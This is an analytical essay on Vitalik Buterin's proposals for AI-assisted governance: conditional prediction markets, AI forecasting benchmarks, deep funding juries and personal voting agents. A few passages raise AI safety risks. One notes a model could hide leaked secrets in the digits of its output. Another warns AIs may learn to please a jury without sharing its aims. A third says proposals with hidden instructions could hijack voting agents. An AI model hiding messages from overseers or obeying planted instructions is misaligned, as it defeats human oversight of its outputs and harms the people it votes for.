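*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that traders can create the bias by themselves. If someone proposed building a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, traders might believe that a market would approve such a waste only if the economy was strong. They would then pay more for contracts that depend on approval, which makes approval more likely, even if they all know the statue does harm. Deciding occasional cases by coin flip hardly helps. If approval goes with good times 90% of the time, deciding 5% of cases at random only reduces this to 88%.

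Much of this dispute is about whether prices already reflect what traders know when the decision is made. If they do, approval reveals nothing new about the economy, and the bull's price reflects only the bull's effects. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare. His critic replies that it is worst when knowledge is scattered among many people, which is when a market would be most useful. There is little evidence from real organizations. Ford once ran markets on whether customers would like a car feature if the company tested it, and prices for the weaker features were much too high. The critic guesses that traders assumed Ford would test only good ideas. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices as sceptically as any other correlation.

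DAOs have an additional problem, because the people who propose a policy can also trade on it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a consultant who asks a DAO for $1 million for useless work. The DAO's tokens would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed, and the proposal passes only if the "pass" price is 2% higher than the "fail" price. The consultant buys "pass" tokens at $1.02, losing 4 cents on each. If other traders sell the consultant only 10 million tokens, the trades lose $400,000 and the consultant still gains $600,000 overall. One commenter thought the attack more theoretical than practical, since holders would expect further raids on the treasury and sell more heavily. The post offers no complete defence except human reviewers, who would have to be trusted not to favour their own proposals.

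### A market that predicts a human panel

Another idea, which Buterin credits to Hanson, largely avoids the problem of cause and effect because traders only have to forecast what a group of people would say. If a community trusts a panel of experts that is slow and expensive, it can open a market on what the panel would decide for each question and act on the price. It calls the panel in only 0.01% of cases, and those verdicts settle the bets. Traders who can imitate the panel make money, so over time the price should approximate the panel's judgement at low cost. Buterin suggested this for social media moderation and for DAOs, whose members face more votes than they have time for.

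A calculation that is not in Buterin's essay shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the panel accepts the freelancer's translation, and an AI knows that the chance of acceptance is 80%. In an ordinary market, the AI would expect to earn 20 cents a share. If the market has a 0.0001 chance of calling the panel and otherwise refunds everyone, the expected profit falls to 0.0001 × $0.20, or $0.00002 a share. Buying 1,000 shares for $600 would then earn two cents on average. At 4% annual interest, $600 would earn more than six cents in a day, so the bet isn't worth making unless the refund arrives within about seven hours.

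The stakes, the subsidies or the number of markets would have to be very large to make research worthwhile. An AI that made the same bet in a million markets would expect to earn $20,000, provided it could reuse its money quickly.

Refunds also make manipulation cheap. To get the market to reject the translation and keep its $500, the company could bet $1 million on rejection and expect to lose at most $100. An honest trader would gain almost nothing by betting against it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives a similar example, in which a market settles only 1% of the time but officials usually follow its price. A bad contractor could profitably risk about 160 times the value of the contract to keep that price up.

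Buterin listed other options that change these numbers. For example, the community could call the panel for the most heavily traded questions, so a $1 million bet on a $500 job would attract attention. But an attacker could then stay just below the threshold, or bet heavily in many markets to exhaust the panel.

The market could also pay everybody zero when it doesn't call the panel. Each share would then have an expected value of $0.00008, so an AI that buys a million of them at $0.00006 each spends $60 and expects a profit of $20. This ties up much less money, but the market has to be able to pay $1 million if those shares win.

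His remaining option is to round the market price to yes or no and treat the result as the truth. Most of the time, traders would then be predicting each other instead of the panel. Researchers have designed more sophisticated markets that settle themselves, but *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these reward honesty only if all traders start from the same beliefs.

### How well AIs forecast in late 2026

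All these designs need AIs that forecast well, and the evidence on this point has moved strongly in Buterin's favour. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability, compares AIs with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms.

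Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs are being compared with a human score from 2024. The company earns its money from superforecasters, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same caveat.

A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem because humans and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives up his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

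Wilson's results also bear on Buterin's image of thousands of AIs swarming over a question. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12 points. A market might do better than such a team, because bots that keep losing run out of money and bots that win can place larger bets. But this takes time, and it doesn't help if most of the bots make the same mistakes.

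It is less clear how much the AIs add to the information already in market prices. On the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction platforms, forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price they saw. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. A new market about a scam website has no price to copy, so these results don't show how well AIs would do there.

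Some AIs seem to make money from trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large US prediction market. But success stories from founders are a biased sample, and they don't show how much of the trading is now done by AIs. Researchers have also tested AI traders in *Prediction Arena* (2026), which lets models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket, the models search the whole site for opportunities.

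Alexander says one of these systems charged him $8 to answer a question about the common cold, for which it consulted 212 sources in five minutes. A $50 subsidy would cover six such forecasts, but in a market with $10 of volume, one would use up most of the money. Markets that small need much cheaper forecasts, which may be less accurate.

### What real prediction markets became

Prediction markets have grown enormously since Buterin's essays, though mostly in ways he dislikes. The economist Justin Wolfers helped make the academic case for freeing them from restrictions. In Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026), he writes that their odds did beat the polls and pundits, but that roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is now bet on sports. He also describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on what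 the president would say. Traders who suspect they are betting against someone with inside information may stop trading.

Insider trading is awkward for info finance because it can make prices more accurate. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes bets that reveal military secrets to the world. The market is making hidden facts public, as Buterin designed info finance to do, but this also makes them available to the enemy. The platforms have also damaged their own reputation for truth. Masnick, in Techdirt's posts on *prediction markets*, discusses a Wall Street Journal report that influencers hired by Polymarket had faked winning bets. Minnesota has made prediction markets a crime, according to Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson (2026), in *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*.

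Buterin, who has invested in Polymarket, used to defend prediction markets. In DL News' *Prediction markets no riskier than stock markets*, he told critics that they should be compared with social media. By February 2026 he was starting to worry that the platforms were "over-converging to an unhealthy product market fit", by which he meant sports betting and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices (The Block, *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*, 2026). Informed traders need somebody to lose money to them. He saw nothing immoral in taking money from people with bad opinions, but thought a platform that depends on such people has a reason to encourage bad opinions.

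Buterin wanted hedgers to replace the gamblers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that rents in a city will jump, and a contract that pays $1 if they do costs 22 cents. A tenant who buys it loses 2 cents on average but gets money when rents jump, much as with insurance. An AI on the tenant's own computer could study past spending and assemble a basket of such contracts for food, transport and housing. The hedgers' average losses give informed traders a steady income without relying on anyone's foolishness. The smallest markets would still need subsidies, though, since hardly anyone needs insurance against a website being a scam.

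In September 2026 Buterin praised Trueo, a prediction market that launched in 2025 on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Trueo had announced that it would move to Ethereum itself, and Buterin called it "ethical and not corposlop", according to The Block's *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum* (2026). "Corposlop" is his insult for soulless corporate products. Trueo says its priorities are attracting traders in important categories and building a more impartial oracle. The endorsement shows what Buterin wants from a prediction market, but Trueo has yet to show that its new oracle works. Whale Alert's *Trueo says Ethereum mainnet will become its primary deployment* (2026) reports that Trueo's token rose 900% in 24 hours around the time of his post.

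## AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel

In November 2024, Buterin called a market that predicts an expert panel's judgment the "engine", and the panel, or any other trusted mechanism that doesn't run on money, the "steering wheel". In "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" (February 2025), he made AI the engine and humans the steering wheel, so markets became only one of several ways to use AIs.

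The essay starts from an old complaint about democracy that applies equally to DAOs. A single vote rarely changes the result, so few people study what they are voting on. Some don't vote, which makes it easier for a determined minority to take over. Others copy an influencer or hand their votes to a delegate, and power ends up with a few people. Buterin wants to ask people for perhaps a few hundred bits of information (one bit is a yes or a no), but to have them think hard about each one. AIs would then apply those answers to far more decisions than people could consider themselves.

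### Credible neutrality

The easiest way to do this would be to write everyone's wishes in a text file, give it to one AI and hand over the keys to the treasury. Buterin expects many groups to try this and thinks it will often work well enough. He objects to it for institutions that have to last. These need what he calls credible neutrality, which means people can see from the rules themselves that they don't favour anyone in particular. He lists four conditions:

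- The rules don't name specific people or outcomes.
- The code is open, and anyone can verify that it ran correctly.
- The rules are simple.
- The rules rarely change.

By Buterin's count, a language model meets none of his four conditions for credible neutrality. Training gives it preferences about particular people and outcomes. Publishing its weights doesn't make it readable, and it isn't simple. AI also improves so fast that someone would have to replace the model every few months, and whoever picked the replacement would really be in charge. Cryptographic proofs can now show which model produced an answer, but that only partly meets the condition that a mechanism be open source and publicly verifiable.

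Buterin therefore keeps the arrangement he preferred in 2024, with a simple mechanism as the rules and AIs as the players. He relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find, so AIs can find them and people can check them. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. However, a completed sudoku is either right or wrong, whereas if an AI assigns Alice four times as much credit as Bob for a piece of software, people can only compare that with their own opinion.

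### Scoring a million answers against a hundred

Buterin's main proposal is distilled human judgement. A DAO might face a million questions, such as how much credit each contributor deserves or which comments break its rules.

1. A jury studies about 100 of the questions and answers them carefully.
2. Anyone can submit a full list of a million answers, using an AI, their own judgement or both.
3. A program scores every list against the jury's 100 answers.
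4. The mix of lists that best fits those answers settles all million questions.

Devansh Mehta, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and only gets through 100 (*Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*). Several AIs grade all 1,000, and the one that best matches her 100 grades sets the grades for the other 900. The AIs don't know which 100 she graded, so they have to do well on all of them.

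To divide credit, Buterin suggests asking jurors to compare two contributors, A and B. If a juror says B deserves r times as much as A, and a list gives them shares x_A and x_B, the list's penalty for that answer is

(ln x_B − ln x_A − ln r)²

Its score is the sum of these penalties over all the jury's answers, and lower is better. Because of the logarithms, a ratio that is twice too high costs the same as one that is twice too low. Suppose the jury says r = 4:

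| List | A's share | B's share | B ÷ A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.48 |
| List 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 20% of list 1 and 80% of list 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 4 | 0 |

The mix fits exactly, so A gets 6% of the money and B gets 24%. The people who submitted the lists split their prize in the same proportions as the mix, with 20% for the first and 80% for the second.

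This payment rule removes the reason to submit the same list twice. If one person enters list 2 twice, the best mix might contain 40% of each copy, but that person still earns 80% in total. The rule is weaker against other tricks. A rival who copies list 2 could take part of that 80%, so entries have to stay secret until the deadline. The person who entered list 1 could also add a new list that gives A 0.05 and B 0.20, which fits the jury's answer by itself and could win the whole prize.

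Guessing is more likely to succeed when the jury answers few questions. If people submit 1,000 lists made by flipping coins, and the jury answers 100 yes-or-no questions, there is about an 83% chance that at least one list agrees with the jury on 65 or more.

### Passing credit upstream

Deep funding applies this method to a graph that records how much of the credit for one project belongs to another. Buterin's example traces the intellectual origins of Ethereum. In a simulated round, the cypherpunk movement got 20.5% of the credit. It kept 40% of that for its own ideas and passed 60% to its influences, and 17.3% of what it passed on went to libertarian minarchism and anarchism, which favour a minimal state or none. The same tradition influenced Bitcoin's monetary philosophy, which got 19.5% of the credit and passed on 64.8%, with 20.1% of that going to the libertarians. To find their total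 share, you multiply the numbers along each path and add the paths:

0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.047

If someone gave $100 to Ethereum's intellectual ancestors, about $4.70 would go to this one.

The practical use is in funding open-source software, where programs rely on other programs whose authors may earn nothing from it. A donor could send money to one project, and some of it would go to everything that project depends on, split according to the shares in the graph. Errors in the shares multiply along a path, so if two shares are each 50% too high, the payment at the end is 125% too high.

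### What happened in the pilots

The first pilot began in late 2024. According to Mehta, it covered about 4,300 code repositories that matter to Ethereum, 34 of them core projects. Buterin committed over $170,000 for the repositories, and another $30,000 would be split among the best models.

By the end of March 2025, 51 jurors had made 611 comparisons. *Deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that when two jurors compared the same pair of core projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. For the more varied projects further down the graph, they agreed 89% of the time. If every juror has the same chance of picking the more valuable project, 63% agreement means that chance is only about 75%, since 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63. Even a model that always picked the more valuable project would then disagree with a juror on about a quarter of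 the core pairs. The analysis nonetheless treats the 89% as a sign that the method is ready for wider use. It also found little evidence that longer thinking led to better answers.

Jurors had more trouble saying how much better one project was. Allan Niemerg, who built a new voting app for the project, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that their median answer was that the better project was 5 times as valuable, while the weights that best reconciled all the answers implied a median of only 1.8 times. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. That answer helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the money. Because the penalty is a square, such extreme answers have a lot of influence. A list that gave the two projects equal weight would get a penalty of (ln 999)² ≈ 48, about 100 times the penalty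 for list 1 in the table.

A smaller trial in late 2025 used about 700 comparisons of 45 repositories and attracted 30 entries, according to the organizers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Entrants found it hard to match the jurors' answers. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, ignored outside information and had a program find the 45 weights that minimized the official penalty on 374 of those answers. The average penalty was still 4.22, equivalent to missing a juror's ratio by a factor of about eight. No other weights could have done better on those 374 answers, and most of the error came from jurors contradicting each other or themselves.

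Some more complicated models did worse. In the same thread, one entrant describes a neural network that reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard and then scored nothing on the hidden answers. A team that joined with five hours left briefly took first place by fitting a simple formula to answers the leaderboard used. More encouragingly for Buterin, David Gasquez entered a committee of language models that imitated jurors, and it ranked very high without training on the jury data.

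Models did well on an easier task in spring 2025. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) describes a contest to predict how the grants platform Gitcoin would distribute $1.5 million. It drew 11 entries in 36 hours, and the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. But that round depended largely on public donations, and the winning models were predicting popularity from clues such as past donor numbers and social media attention. A reader commented below the retrospective on Gitcoin's forum that the real test was whether anyone would pay for such predictions. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, Buterin thought the idea was worth refining and wanted a prediction market version developed further.

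The organizers had already started to build a market. In the contests, one person could submit many models and collect a prize for whichever happened to be right. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta argue that a market solves this because traders have to bet money on each prediction. They also think a market could correct for the jury's bias. If traders don't know who the jurors are, they can't predict individual quirks and should bet on the true value instead. That would remove the effect of individual quirks, but not of prejudices that most Ethereum experts share, because traders could still predict those.

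The current round has $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies. When the organizers published their update, about 50 people had supplied 500 judgments, but model builders had traded only $1,500. Raising a repository's share from 1% to 2% would earn it an extra $3,500, more than twice the amount traded. A manipulator loses money if the jury later disagrees with the price, but with so little money in the market, honest traders may not be able to correct the price before then. Contestants were still submitting models in May 2026 (*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026)), and the organizers planned to make the final allocation only after Gitcoin's next round.

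The design has also become less neutral by Buterin's own standard. The winning model from the trial helped decide which repositories could take part. Three people, including Mehta, decide which judgments count. The organizers added their own repository to the list of recipients. They disclose all this and call the committee a stopgap. But the mechanism now has three linked markets, an eligibility model and a named committee, so it is no longer simple.

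### Gaming the models and pleasing the jury

Buterin anticipates several of these difficulties in his essay. He notes that expert jurors give better answers when they choose what to judge, but they may then favour people they know and leave other work unjudged. Assigning questions to jurors at random avoids this, but they will often know little about the questions they get.

Niemerg's app tries to solve that problem with AI. It shows jurors a summary of each project and a suggested answer, which he intended as a reference point they could reject. Jurors liked the summaries. But the suggestions came from a language model instructed to agree more than 90% of the time with a ranking derived from Gasquez's weights, and Gasquez was a leading contestant. If jurors drift towards the suggestions, models that resemble his will score better, and AI will partly shape the human judgments that are meant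 to steer it.

Even with suggestions, few people wanted to be jurors. The app launched in December 2025 with a repost from Buterin, and after about three months only 20 or so people had completed the whole process. Niemerg blames motivation more than the interface. He recommends requiring each project to supply a juror before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also be judging their competitors.

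Contributors can also try to fool the models, for example by producing large amounts of impressive but useless code. Suppose 0.1% of a million items are fakes. A random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 90% of the time, so a model that ignores them usually loses nothing. Buterin's remedy is to let anyone challenge an item, which guarantees that the jury will judge it. The challenger earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it doesn't. This gives developers a reason to catch fakes, if challengers can spot them and the jury has time to look.

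A harder problem is that the mechanism rewards AIs for agreeing with the jury even when the jury is wrong. The judges of the contest write-ups treated this as the whole purpose. One criticized an entrant for trying to "do better" than the jurors instead of imitating them. But another accused Niemerg of gaming the system for building one AI persona for each juror. An AI that learns a juror's habits will beat one that understands software better, as long as the test uses similar jurors. Mehta sees the contest as a form of AI alignment, since only AIs that predict their operators' decisions gain influence. But an AI can predict people's decisions without sharing their aims, and one that has learned what impresses a jury could use that knowledge against it.

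Private information is another difficulty, because a model might need a company's internal chats to judge who did useful work, and sending those to every contestant would be reckless. Buterin suggests using the cryptographic tools from his 2024 essay to run the models on encrypted data and release only their finished lists. Humans then couldn't compete, because they can't be allowed to read the data. The lists could also still leak secrets, since a model designed to leak them could hide text in the last digits of a million numbers.

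### Whose values the formula contains

Even if a jury judges perfectly, someone has to choose the question it answers. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant in deep funding, argues that every funding algorithm makes a value judgement, however technical it looks. The question in the pilots was how much each project had contributed to Ethereum. The team that joined with five hours left pointed out that this rewards past contributions, while a funder might prefer to pay for whatever will help most in future. For example, an ageing project with many good substitutes could deserve a lot of credit but need very little money.

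The choice of formula also matters. Gasquez's notes, also called *Deep Funding*, report that one way of combining the jurors' answers gave 30% of the weight to the repository of Ethereum improvement proposals, a share jurors found unreasonable. duemelin's squared penalties gave it 17%. Gasquez also asks how anyone would know whether deep funding works, since there is no independent measure of a good allocation. *The Legitimacy Engine* adds that the public couldn't see how organizers picked the jury, and that 64.5% of the comparisons came from a single juror, so nobody could check them against a second opinion.

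Buterin's mechanism still depends on people's values, since members decide the goal and the jurors' answers express what they care about. He argues that a simple rule gives its designer few places to hide a bias. He also claims an advantage he calls "incentive smoothing", which has two parts named after properties of good ciphers. Diffusion means that no single decision has a large effect on any one person. Confusion means that it is hard to work out how a decision will affect someone's interests. Together they make bribery less worthwhile, much as a government that passes general laws is harder to corrupt than one that awards money to specific companies.

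The pilots had little diffusion, as the juror who compared Solidity with Remix showed. More answers per project and a gentler penalty for extreme ones would help. Confusion is more difficult, because it conflicts with what the critics want. *The Legitimacy Engine* objects that nobody can trace why a project received a particular sum, but if people could trace it easily, a briber could too. Publishing the jurors' answers and reasons after the money is paid out would be a reasonable compromise, and the organizers already plan to release the evaluations at the end of the current round.

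### Agents that vote for their owners

*The Legitimacy Engine* proposes giving each member a personal AI, or "Sim", that studies proposals and recommends how to vote. Buterin made a similar proposal in February 2026, in which each person would have an agent that learns their views from their writing, conversations and instructions, then votes as they would. When an issue is important and the agent isn't sure what its owner thinks, it should explain the issue and ask. He still rejected AI as the government, which he said "leads to slop when AI is weak" and maximizes doom once it is strong, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*.

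Rodrigues (2026), reporting for CoinDesk, describes the other parts of the plan. Zero-knowledge proofs would hide how each person voted, to prevent bribery and coercion, and secure computing would let agents use confidential information. Prediction markets would reward good proposals and filter out spam.

Unlike the jury, this design counts every member's values, not just those of the 50 people who agreed to serve, and it doesn't assume that a single correct answer exists. But it gives up the jury's main strength, which is that humans regularly test the AIs on questions the AIs can't predict. An agent that is wrongly confident about its owner's opinion won't ask her, and she may never find out. She could test it by voting on a random sample herself before seeing its choices. But even if the agent matched her on all 20 votes in a sample, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

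Independent mistakes mostly cancel out when thousands of agents vote. But if most members use the same model, a proposal with hidden instructions could win thousands of votes at once. A jury that read the proposal might notice those instructions.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's account of what is wrong with DAO voting but proposes that people cast their own votes, protected by cryptography. BeTrueCore is promoting its own system, and secret ballots alone don't give anyone time to study a thousand proposals. Still, its objection to AI voting has some merit. Days before he proposed these voting agents, Buterin had warned against lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs. An agent keeps that distance short if it asks its owner about every important vote, but not if it asks only twice a year.
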